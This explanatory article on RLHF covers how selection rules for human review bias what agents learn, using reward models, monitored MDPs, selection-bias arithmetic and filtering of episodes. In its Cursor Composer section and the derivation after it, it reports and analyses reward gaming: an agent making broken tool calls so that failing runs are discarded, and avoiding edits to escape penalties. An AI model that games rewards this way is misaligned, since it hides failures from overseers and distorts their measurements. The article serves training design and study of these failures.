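# Choosing Which Agent Episodes Humans Review, and How the Choice Biases Learning

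## How the choice of episodes to review shapes what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it when people can recognize good behavior but nobody can write a formula for it, as with a simulated robot's backflip or a chatbot's reply to a medical question. An agent produces far more behavior than people can judge, so a selection rule determines which part they review. The rule may be random sampling, a program that flags unusual cases, or, if nobody designed one, the habits of whoever had time to look.

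The rule for choosing episodes matters because the agent learns from the reviewers' judgments, and its developers rely largely on the same judgments to understand it. If the agent behaves differently in the episodes nobody reviewed, it can learn the wrong lessons and its developers can misjudge it.

### The training loop

An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run of an agent on a task, including everything the agent observed and did. For a language model, it is a transcript. The agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions, which training changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularized the training loop that is now standard. The policy produces episodes, and a program cuts clips of one or two seconds from them. The program shows the clips in pairs to a person, who says which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare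 them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those answers. Its predictions serve as the reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. The adjusted policy produces new episodes, and the person compares clips from some of them.

The link between reward and choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $R_A$ be the reward model's total for clip A, added up over every step in the clip, and $R_B$ the total for clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

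$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%; if A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models, but compares whole responses to a prompt instead of clips.

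The reward model is fit only to pairs that people compared. If nobody reviewed a behavior, the value the model assigns to it comes from its resemblance to behavior that people did judge.

An agent can learn very well even when people review only a small share of its behavior. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons, each taking three to five seconds, performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The interactions without feedback still trained the policy, through predicted rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), one benefit of a separate reward model is that the agent can use unlabeled episodes to refine its behavior and explore.

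### Judged on everything, rewarded on little

A year before that experiment, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had described the general problem, calling it semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. The episodes on which it sees the reward may be random, or the agent may request the ones most useful for learning. As a simple first experiment, the paper proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a basic control task, to test whether the agent still learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward on every episode.

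Kaufmann and colleagues found that the problem's name was falling out of use and classified the problem under RLHF. They also explain why it is harder than ordinary active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program picks examples for people to label. The pool of examples in active learning is usually fixed, but a reinforcement learning agent adds to the pool by acting, as well as picking from it.

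Amodei and colleagues took ignoring unlabeled episodes during training as the baseline and expected it to be very slow. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, found a worse problem, which is that ignoring unlabeled data can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In their experiment, a simulated robot waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses reward for overwatering or for spilling on the floor. At each step it can ask for monitoring, which reveals the reward but reduces it by 0.2. If it does not ask, the reward stays hidden but still counts, so the best policy is to water properly and never ask. An agent that discarded the hidden steps learned to ask for monitoring whenever it watered, and one that treated hidden rewards as zero asked all the time. The agent that did learn to water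 without asking used a reward model, fitted on the monitored steps, to estimate the hidden rewards.

### From the selection rule to the agent's behavior

Filling in missing rewards is extrapolation, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling then showed it both working and failing. They removed the agent's option to ask and made the reward visible only in the left half of the room. When both halves had the same plants, the agent watered properly in both. Then they placed cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus loses a point, and cacti look different from other plants in the agent's input, but the training data never included this penalty. Across ten runs, the agent watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Every label it had received was correct, but the reward model was wrong in the half of the room where it had no labels.

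Extrapolation can err in different directions. In another test with unfamiliar plants, the agent watered one type 4.01 times per episode, though this figure varied widely between runs, and never watered two other types. It watered ordinary plants in the monitored half 3.28 times per episode.

The weakness in the toy example of the plant grid also exists in language models, where training tends to move the policy toward outputs that the reward model wrongly scores high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the policy's outputs after optimization. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) observes that the reward model is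 typically inaccurate away from its data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the effect over one training run, in which the reward came from written scoring criteria and not from human labels. On medical questions unlike those in training, the optimized score and the true score rose together until about step 240, when the true score peaked at 31.2%. The true score then fell while the optimized score climbed to 72%.

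Malik and colleagues measured how a mismatch between the reward model and the policy affects training. They used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with quite different benchmark scores gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts than the policy was training on, and dropped most when it came from a different model lineage. The experiment did not vary which episodes people reviewed, so it applies to selection rules only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

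An error of extrapolation need not last. A few visible penalties for watering cacti would begin to correct it. Where nobody looks, the policy gets no such direct correction, however long training runs, and the policy's own habits can make matters worse. Casper and colleagues describe how, when reward model and policy learn together, behaviors that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data and behaviors that it underrates disappear. Reviewers can still mark down an overrated behavior, provided the selection rule reaches it. But suppose the reward model scores clarifying questions too low early on. The agent stops asking them, and from then on no reviewer has one to approve of, whatever the rule. (Old labels have a related weakness: in the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues sometimes got an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, after training on early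 comparisons alone.)

Making the agent cautious is a partial remedy. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimized the policy against the most pessimistic of those they sampled. Watering of the unfamiliar plant, which the agent had been overwatering, fell to about a fifth, and the agent still watered ordinary plants. The method makes an agent hold back in situations nobody has judged, but it can't show whether the unfamiliar plant needed water.

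The choice of episodes also affects the agent through its developers, who use what they have seen to decide what to fix, what data to collect next and whether to release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how traditional evaluations can miss new misbehaviors and leave developers surprised after release. *Expanding on sycophancy*, also from OpenAI, recounts an earlier case in which an update made ChatGPT too agreeable although the evaluations before launch had generally looked good. To catch such problems before release, *Predicting LLM safety* proposes taking a representative set of real conversations, keeping their opening turns and having the candidate model write the next response.

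Checks on the reward model have the same weakness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy only relative to some set of outputs. Benchmarks usually contain outputs from other models, while in training the reward model scores the current policy's own (on-policy) outputs. A high benchmark score may therefore not mean that the reward model is accurate on the outputs it scores in training.

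### Three selection rules and the same 1,000 episodes

An episode's inclusion probability is the chance that the selection rule picks it for review. Random review selects episodes by chance, with known inclusion probabilities.

In triggered review, people review the episodes that an automatic score marks as novel, uncertain or suspicious. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. OpenAI, on its alignment research blog, describes having AI judges search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The same score could also be used to choose which conversations people read.

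In reviewer-chosen review, the reviewer chooses which episodes to judge or steers the agent into them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which people stepped in when the agent failed, which concentrated the data where the agent was weakest. Volunteered feedback, such as a user's thumbs-up, is similar because the user decides whether to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction, and that the lack of one doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the response.

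Real processes mix these selection methods. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in realistic workflows, drew 80 runs for each combination of model and surrounding software, 20 with full marks and 60 from several lower score bands. Poor runs are overrepresented on purpose, but each record includes the run's probability of being selected, so an analyst can correct the imbalance by weighting.

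Different rules for choosing episodes can give very different results. In this example, an agent completes 1,000 episodes. Of these, 900 are routine and include 45 failures, and 100 are unusual and include 40 failures, so the true failure rate is 8.5%. Reviewers have time for 100 episodes and judge each one correctly.

Under random review, every episode has a 10% chance of being selected. The reviewers see about 90 routine episodes and 10 unusual ones, and report a failure rate of 8.5% on average, though a single sample could easily give 5% or 12%. They also typically find only eight or nine of the 85 failures.

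Suppose instead that a trigger sends the reviewers the 100 unusual episodes. They find 40 failures and report a failure rate of 40%, nearly five times the true rate. They miss the other 45 failures, more than half of the total. If the developers then fix everything the reviewers found and nothing else changes, the next review will show a failure rate of zero, but the true rate will be 4.5%.

When a reviewer looks for failures, the failure rate they report depends on their skill. A perfect reviewer would pick all 85 failures and 15 sound episodes, and report a rate of 85%. A more realistic reviewer might be ten times as likely to pick any given failing episode as any given sound one, and would report about 48%. If practice made that reviewer twenty times as likely to pick the failing episode, the reported rate would rise to 65% even though the agent had not changed.

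| Selection rule | Inclusion probability | Reported failure rate | Failures found, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 10% for every episode | 8.5% on average | 8 or 9 |
| Triggered review of unusual episodes | 100% if unusual, 0% if routine | 40% | 40 |
| Reviewer hunting for failures (tenfold preference) | about 57% if failing, 6% if sound | about 48% | about 48 |

Selection bias is a systematic difference between what the reviewed episodes show and what all episodes would show. Here, using the trigger to choose episodes produces a bias of 31.5 percentage points. Results from random review also vary from sample to sample, but this variation is not bias because it averages out over repeated draws.

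The trigger's 40% failure rate is correct for unusual episodes but not for the agent overall. The hunter's rates are also wrong within each group. About 35% of the routine episodes that the tenfold hunter picks are failures, when the true rate is 5%. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a judgment exists depends on what the judgment would have been. A reward model fitted to those pass-or-fail marks without correction would rate routine work as far riskier than it is.

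Still, the trigger and the hunter each supply about five times as many failures as random review does, and a reward model needs examples of failure. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which examples are distributed much as in deployment, but with extra weight on those that are difficult for the reward model.

### Selection bias and errors of judgment

Unlike the reviewers in the example, real reviewers make mistakes, which is a separate problem from the choice of episodes. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also describe a simulated robot hand that learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because people watching a flat image could not tell the difference. In a table of common errors in preference data, *Deep Reinforcement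 Learning* (2026) lists favoring long answers and favoring confident ones, with remedies such as controlling for length and checking facts. It lists different remedies, including repeated data collection, for when the policy produces unusual outputs.

One way to tell selection bias from the reviewers' own bias is to imagine that the same people reviewed every episode. The gap between 40% and 8.5% would disappear, because selection caused it, but the reviewers' preference for long answers would remain. More careful reviewing doesn't fix selection bias, because reviewers still can't judge episodes they never see.

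In practice, errors of judgment can be hard to separate from the effects of which episodes get reviewed. On most of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried, human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and often only matched simulated feedback that used 40% fewer labels. They suggest that contractors may have made mistakes or disagreed with each other, which would be errors of judgment. They also suggest that contractors may have labeled at an uneven pace, concentrating the labels in narrow parts of the game. This selection was unplanned, and the experiment does not show how much of the shortfall it caused.

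## Episodes that never reach a reviewer

Some episodes leave the pipeline before any selection rule applies. A customer's settings may bar the developer from using the data, a program may delete a run because its output is garbled, or a reviewer may click "skip". The first step in designing a review process is therefore to count everything the agent did and record how many episodes dropped out at each stage and why. Without that record, a random sample describes only the episodes that remained. Later weighting can't correct for the lost episodes because their inclusion probability was zero.

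### Which users and prompts supply the data

Developers publish little about this stage. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One of the fuller descriptions is therefore an old one, about InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of their prompts from OpenAI customers who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. They used no data from customers who had built the models into their own products. Playground users saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on their data. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, and filtered out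 training prompts that contained personal information. Labelers skipped inputs whose task was very unclear. More than 96% of what remained was in English.

Each of these steps has a good reason, and each changes whose episodes count. Under the cap, someone who wrote 200 prompts could contribute all of them, while someone who wrote 2,000 could contribute a tenth. That keeps a few heavy users from dominating the data, but it also thins out whatever heavy users do differently. The cap at least does measurable damage: if a program draws the 200 at random and records the original total, the inclusion probability is known. Nobody can say the same of customers who were never in the pool. (A notice, as in the Playground, removes only those whom it puts off. A switch that turns off training removes everyone who uses it, quite possibly the people with the most sensitive work.)

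A held-out test set doesn't reveal this kind of gap if it comes from the same source as the training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested on customers who had supplied no training data, which is a sound check against memorizing particular users, but their main test prompts also came through the Playground. That source also limited what labelers could judge. Ouyang and colleagues first asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, especially with Playground data.

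Some prompts are missing from a log of real use because what people ask of the current agent depends on what they have found it can do. When the team started, customers rarely gave the existing GPT-3 models plain instructions, so labelers had to write the first instruction prompts by hand.

An agent can still succeed where its data is thin. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But Ouyang and colleagues found this by probing the model informally, and could not have learned it from the collected data alone.

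### Broken and overlong runs

Automatic filters remove a second group of episodes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta prepared examples of tool calls, in which a language model uses a program such as a search engine. The team removed around 30% of the single-call examples because the call could not run or the formatting was wrong. For generated code, they ran a parser, a style checker and tests, had the model revise code that failed, and kept only the dialogs that passed every check.

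These filters selected data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it gets. Deleting a bad example is a sensible way to discourage the behavior in that setting, because the model never practices it. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces the behavior itself, so deleting a bad episode removes the penalty but doesn't stop the agent from repeating the behavior. The same filter can therefore have the opposite effect when a team moves it from one kind of training to the other.

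Episodes also commonly go unreviewed because they are too long. The Llama 3 team found it largely impractical to have people annotate very long inputs, because reading them is so tedious, and relied mostly on synthetic examples. Fine-tuning only on short examples made the model significantly worse at handling long inputs, and mixing in just 0.1% of synthetic long examples gave the best balance across short and long tasks. In a later stage, which trained the model directly on preference pairs, using only short data did no harm as long as the model already handled long inputs well. The team suspects this is because the later stage involved fewer training steps. The difference is a reason to test the effect of leaving out long examples at each stage.

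AI judges also fail to score some episodes. In *TaP* (2025), a pipeline in which language models rate pairs of responses, a judge sometimes didn't follow the instructions and returned no valid score, in at most seven of 300 sampled cases. A loss of about 2% hardly matters if it is spread evenly across episodes, but it could matter a good deal if the failures all come from one type of episode, such as very long transcripts.

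### Ties and skipped comparisons

Training can exclude episodes that humans have reviewed. For Llama 3, annotators compared two responses and marked the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The team trained on pairs with the first two grades and discarded the pairs with similar responses.

A rule that discards ties would throw out a larger share of the data as the agent improves and the remaining differences become subtle. *Llama 2* (2023) reports on more than a million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 batches. The share of pairs that annotators found negligibly different, or could not decide between, rose sharply from early batches to late ones, because better models more often produced two equally good answers.

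Discarding ties also changes what the reward model learns from the remaining pairs. Suppose annotators compare a long style of answer with a short one 100 times. They clearly prefer the long answer 30 times and the short one 10 times, and call the other 60 pairs ties. Without the ties, the long style wins 75% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward lead of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the long style wins 60%, and its lead is only $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Discarding the ties makes the lead nearly three times as large, even though the annotators made no mistakes.

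Forcing annotators to choose does not solve the problem. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. On the eight-point scale, annotators must favor one option, and because training usually reduces their answer to a win or loss, an arbitrary preference can count as much as a firm one.

The evidence on skipping is more reassuring, though it comes from simulation. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built artificial reviewers, called teachers, for four simulated robot tasks. One teacher discards a pair of clips if even the better one earns less than a set threshold, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. Another answers 50-50 when the two clips earn nearly the same. On a difficult four-legged walking task, agents with either of these teachers did better than agents whose teacher always named the better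 clip. Teachers that gave wrong answers, for instance by flipping one label in ten, often hurt performance considerably. Perhaps agents learn little about walking from a forced choice between two poor attempts.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, welcome the B-Pref benchmark but object that it does not rest on human data. The objection matters here because the InstructGPT labelers skipped when the task was unclear, and B-Pref did not test that kind of skipping. Its artificial teacher skips when the true reward is low.

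When a teacher in *B-Pref* skips a pair, the reward model loses one comparison, but the clips stay in the policy's training with predicted rewards, which also protects the agents. Removing an episode from the policy's training altogether has a different effect.

### The Cursor Composer cases

A training system can drop an episode that has no judgment, count its reward as zero, count it as bad, or fill in a prediction. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three of these four options in the plant-watering experiment, and only prediction produced the right behavior. A policy can learn to exploit the choice of option, as a commercial coding agent later did.

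*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the AI agent in its code editor, partly on live customer sessions. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from its sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its evaluations and, if they show no significant regression, releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data is on-policy or nearly so. In a live comparison, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

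Composer calls tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a broken call never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

In the second case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since code it did not write could not earn a penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, which they do not describe in detail, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if left unchecked. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the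 reward function until the rate stabilized.

In this second case, the episode stayed in training and only one part of its reward was missing, which makes the problem harder to fix. A broken tool call is nearly always a fault, so it is safe to penalize. But penalizing every question would teach the agent to go ahead without asking, even when it should ask.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice, and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That is fair for behavior that the reward covers. The users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but the pipeline was discarding their sessions. The editing rate exposed the second problem, and a developer can compute it for every session, judged or not. Developers can just as easily track the share of sessions that each filter removes,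 and a sudden rise in that share is a warning.

The same pipeline may soon lose episodes in another way. Users now respond within about an hour of an edit, well inside the five-hour cycle, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer background tasks, with users coming back only every few hours or less often. If a cycle ends before the user returns, the longest tasks will have no verdict unless the pipeline waits for them. The team is working on adapting to this slower feedback.

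### Why dropping an episode is not neutral

Dropping an episode looks like the cautious choice, since it adds no possibly mistaken reward. A short derivation shows why it can still teach the agent something. In a policy-gradient method, the common family of algorithms to which PPO belongs, each episode changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{episode})$$

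Here $r$ is the episode's reward, and $\pi_\theta(\text{episode})$ is the probability the policy gave to its actions in that episode. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction of change that would make those actions more likely. Developers subtract the baseline $b$ from the reward to reduce noise. The update makes an episode more likely if its reward is above $b$ and less likely if it is below. A dropped episode contributes exactly zero, just as it would if its reward equaled $b$.

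If an agent succeeds in 20% of its honest attempts at a hard task, and the reward is +1 for success and -1 for failure, an attempt earns $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$ on average. With a baseline of 0, training on these attempts makes them less likely. The pipeline drops broken calls, so they don't contribute to the update, but they become more likely because the two probabilities must add up to one.

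The size of the push toward broken calls depends on the baseline $b$. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent makes a broken call on this task, controlled by a single parameter through a logistic curve. The average push is then $q(1-q)(b+0.6)$. If the baseline is the average reviewed reward on this task, then $b=-0.6$ and the push vanishes. If the baseline is an average over many tasks, most of them easier, the push is stronger. With an overall success rate of 80%, for example, $b=+0.6$ and the push is twice as large as with $b=0$.

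The table gives the push toward broken calls for three ways of treating them, leaving out the common factor $q(1-q)$.

| Treatment of broken calls | Baseline 0 | Baseline -0.6 (this task's average) | Baseline +0.6 (average over easier tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | +0.6 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Counted as 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Counted as -1 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 |

Once every episode has a reward, the baseline cancels out, and only the difference in reward between the two options matters. Counting broken calls as zero therefore encourages them on this task, while counting them as failures, as Cursor now does, discourages them. A predicted reward encourages them if it is above -0.6 and discourages them if it is below.

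Cursor does not state its baseline, so the derivation cannot confirm what happened in Composer, but it reproduces the pattern Jackson and colleagues saw. With a baseline of 0, dropping episodes encourages broken calls only on tasks where the agent fails more than half the time, and discourages them on easier ones.

Even a baseline matched to the task removes only this first-order push, and only if it reflects what the agent knows when it makes the broken call. Suppose half of the runs on a task start well and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed 20% of the time. The average reward is 0. An agent that can tell it is in a bad run expects -0.6 if it continues, so it does better by making a broken call and receiving the baseline of 0. If it learns to break off every bad run, the average reviewed reward rises to +0.6. A baseline that tracks this average rises too,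 which makes breaking off even more attractive. The developers would see the success rate among reviewed runs rise from 50% to 80%, while the rate across all runs fell from 50% to 40%.

In a simulated environment, developers can run the same task many times and average the results for a baseline. A customer's request usually arrives only once, so developers have to estimate its baseline from reviewed episodes.

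### When a monitor decides whether the agent sees its reward

The monitored Markov decision process is a general model of such situations. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has an environment with states, a set of actions, and a reward after each action. The monitored version adds a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. After each step, the monitor either shows the agent the true reward from the environment or shows nothing. Hidden reward still counts toward the agent's goal, as in the plant-watering experiment. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room, which stops the feedback but doesn't change the task.

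In these terms, Cursor's filter was analogous to a monitor, and the broken call to an action that switched it off, though Cursor does not use this theory. In a monitored process, reward counts toward the agent's goal even when it is unseen. Cursor's mistake, on this view, was that discarded sessions did not count in training.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a small example to show why learning is hard when an agent can't always see its reward. The agent stands near the left end of a corridor with a small coin in the leftmost cell and a large one in the rightmost. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its reward. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only if it has pushed the button before.

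Many algorithms explore through optimism: they start with a high value estimate for anything untried and correct it after trying it. This fails in the corridor, where the agent takes the small coin without pushing the button, sees no reward, and so has no reason to lower its high estimate. Both coins still look equally good, the small one is closer, and pushing the button carries a known penalty, so the agent keeps collecting the small coin forever. Parisi and colleagues point out that filling in a predicted reward doesn't help by itself, because the prediction model needs observed rewards to learn from.

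Their solution separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. When the least-tried combination has been tried too few times for the time elapsed, the agent goes to that situation and tries that action, even if it loses reward by doing so. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best. The agent explores less over time, and the method provably reaches the best policy as long as there is some way to observe every reward.

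Often, some episodes have no chance of being reviewed. Kazemipour and colleagues give the examples of instruments with limited coverage and supervisors who are never available in the evening. They call a problem unsolvable if some reward always stays hidden, because no amount of experience can then tell the agent which policy is best. Their algorithm instead looks for the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward is as low as it could be. In their example, an agent chooses between a known pile of gold and a path that leads to either a snake or a treasure chest. The agent can never see the end of the path, so it assumes the worst and takes the gold.

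Pessimism can also keep the agent away from rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore spends part of its time seeking out rewards it has not yet seen, and becomes pessimistic only about those it still hasn't observed after enough attempts. It learned faster than the 2024 method in more than four dozen benchmarks. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first bound on how much experience an agent needs in such problems.

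These guarantees apply to small worlds in which a program can list every situation and count visits to it. The plant-watering grid already has more than $10^{18}$ situations, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks and gave up the guarantees. The theory also assumes that the monitor may hide a reward but never shows a false one. For a language agent, the theory is more a way of thinking than a tool. It suggests checking, for each exit, whether the agent's own actions affect it and whether anyone ever sees the episodes that leave through it.

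### Treating unjudged episodes as a mixture

Counting unjudged episodes as bad worked for broken tool calls because nearly all of those episodes were bad. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil examine the case where many unjudged episodes are good.

One method trains an agent to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In effect, the method labels everything the agent does a failure, which is roughly true early in training. Once the agent begins to succeed, the discriminator can distinguish its successes from the expert's only by irrelevant details such as the lighting. The reward then no longer tracks the task, and the agent stops improving.

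Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's episodes as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. The technique, positive-unlabeled learning, needs labeled successes, unlabeled episodes, and an estimate $\eta$ of the share of successes among the unlabeled ones. Let $L$ be the average penalty that a classifier would pay if the right answer for every episode in a group were "failure". Then

$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{unlabeled}} - \eta\,L_{\text{successes}}$$

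Both terms on the right can come from data at hand, so the classifier can learn to recognize failures without any labeled ones. If the average penalty is 0.5 on the unlabeled episodes and 0.9 on known successes, and 40% of the unlabeled episodes are successes, the failures contribute $0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.14$ to the unlabeled average. Dividing by their 60% share gives an average penalty of about 0.23 per failure.

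The method beat a strong version of ordinary imitation by a large margin on a simulated walking task and two tasks with a robot arm, lifting an object and stacking blocks. It depends on two assumptions that a review process can easily break. The first is that the labeled successes resemble the unlabeled ones, which is doubtful if reviewers chose which successes to label. The second is that $\eta$ is known, although it rises as the agent improves. Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed and left tracking it to future work.

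They use the same technique to guard a reward model trained on only some situations. A classifier learns where the model's predictions are reliable, and the agent earns zero everywhere else. Predicted rewards in their setup are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible reward and the agent has no reason to go where the model is unreliable. If rewards were +1 and -1, zero would fall in the middle, and on a hard task the agent could do better by going where the model is unreliable.

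### What a reviewer's silence means

The last way an episode can drop out is the hardest to notice, because the reviewer watches it but gives no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people use silence when they train an agent. Volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase off rats that approached from 12 points around the screen. After each move they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 93 training sessions people usually responded to both right and wrong moves. In 125 they usually rewarded right moves and did nothing after wrong ones. In six they usually punished wrong moves and did nothing after right ones, and in three they rarely responded at all.

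For a trainer who mostly rewards, silence is bad news, and for one who mostly punishes, it is good news. Loftin and colleagues express this with three numbers: the chance $\mu^+$ that a trainer stays silent after a move they think right, the chance $\mu^-$ that they stay silent after a move they think wrong, and the chance $\varepsilon$ that they misjudge the move. The probability of silence is

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

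$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

A reward-focused trainer with $\mu^+=0.1$ and $\mu^-=0.9$ who misjudges 5% of moves stays silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. If a move was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was right to 14%. An agent that mistook this trainer for a punishment-focused one would wrongly raise that chance to 86%. An agent that assumes the two silence rates are equal avoids this error but discards useful information, because it learns nothing from silence. Loftin and colleagues therefore also built an algorithm that infers each trainer's habits from the moves whose correctness it already knows.

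Those habits vary with the people and the setting. When Loftin and colleagues repeated the task with paid online workers, who earned a bonus if the agent learned well, 86% of sessions (446 of 519) showed balanced feedback, compared with 41% among the volunteers. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training groups, where rewarding good behavior and ignoring bad is a familiar method. The studies differed in other ways too, so payment may not be the cause, but a rule for interpreting silence that fits one group of reviewers can be wrong for another.

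Even when reviewers are told how their silence will be interpreted, a different interpretation may work better. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge the moves of a Pac-Man player, and on average they stayed silent 30% of the time. The agent learned best when it took silence as approval, even from teachers who had been told that it would count as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues warn that the task favored this interpretation. The recorded moves were mostly better than random, so labeling every move "good" worked better than labeling every move "bad".

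Silence from users who never rate anything is even harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether they looked at the episode. Designers can avoid most of this guesswork with employed reviewers by using a form that requires an answer for every episode and has separate buttons for "acceptable", "cannot tell" and "did not finish". An empty field then means only that nobody reviewed the episode.

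## Reviewing a random sample

The simplest selection rule is to choose episodes at random from a complete list, so that nobody's habits or hunches affect which ones people judge. This makes random review the standard way to measure how often an agent fails, and a common baseline when researchers test other selection rules in training. It is much weaker at finding rare failures.

### Drawing the sample

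To draw a simple random sample of 100 episodes from 1,000, a program gives every episode a random number and sends the 100 with the lowest numbers to the reviewers. If episodes arrive continuously, the program can instead select each one with a 10% chance as it finishes, though the sample size then varies a little from day to day.

Reviewers have to judge the episodes that the program drew. If they swap a tedious transcript for the next one on the list, long transcripts become less likely to be reviewed, by an unknown amount. When a program picks clips at random from a common pool, an episode cut into 50 clips supplies, on average, ten times as many as one cut into five. Such a sample works for judging how the agent spends its time but not for estimating the share of episodes that fail.

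The failure rate in a simple random sample is unbiased, and it comes with a known margin of error. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ reviewed episodes failed, the usual 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of random samples give a failure rate within this margin of the true rate. In the earlier example, where 8.5% of 1,000 episodes fail and people review 100, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, or 5.2 after correcting for the fact that reviewers saw a tenth of the episodes. Halving the margin takes about four times as many reviews. Cutting it to one percentage point takes about 3,000 reviews, whether the agent completed a hundred thousand episodes or a hundred million.

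The calculation doesn't depend on why the agent fails or whether anyone foresaw the failure. A developer who later thinks of a new question can use the same sample to answer it.

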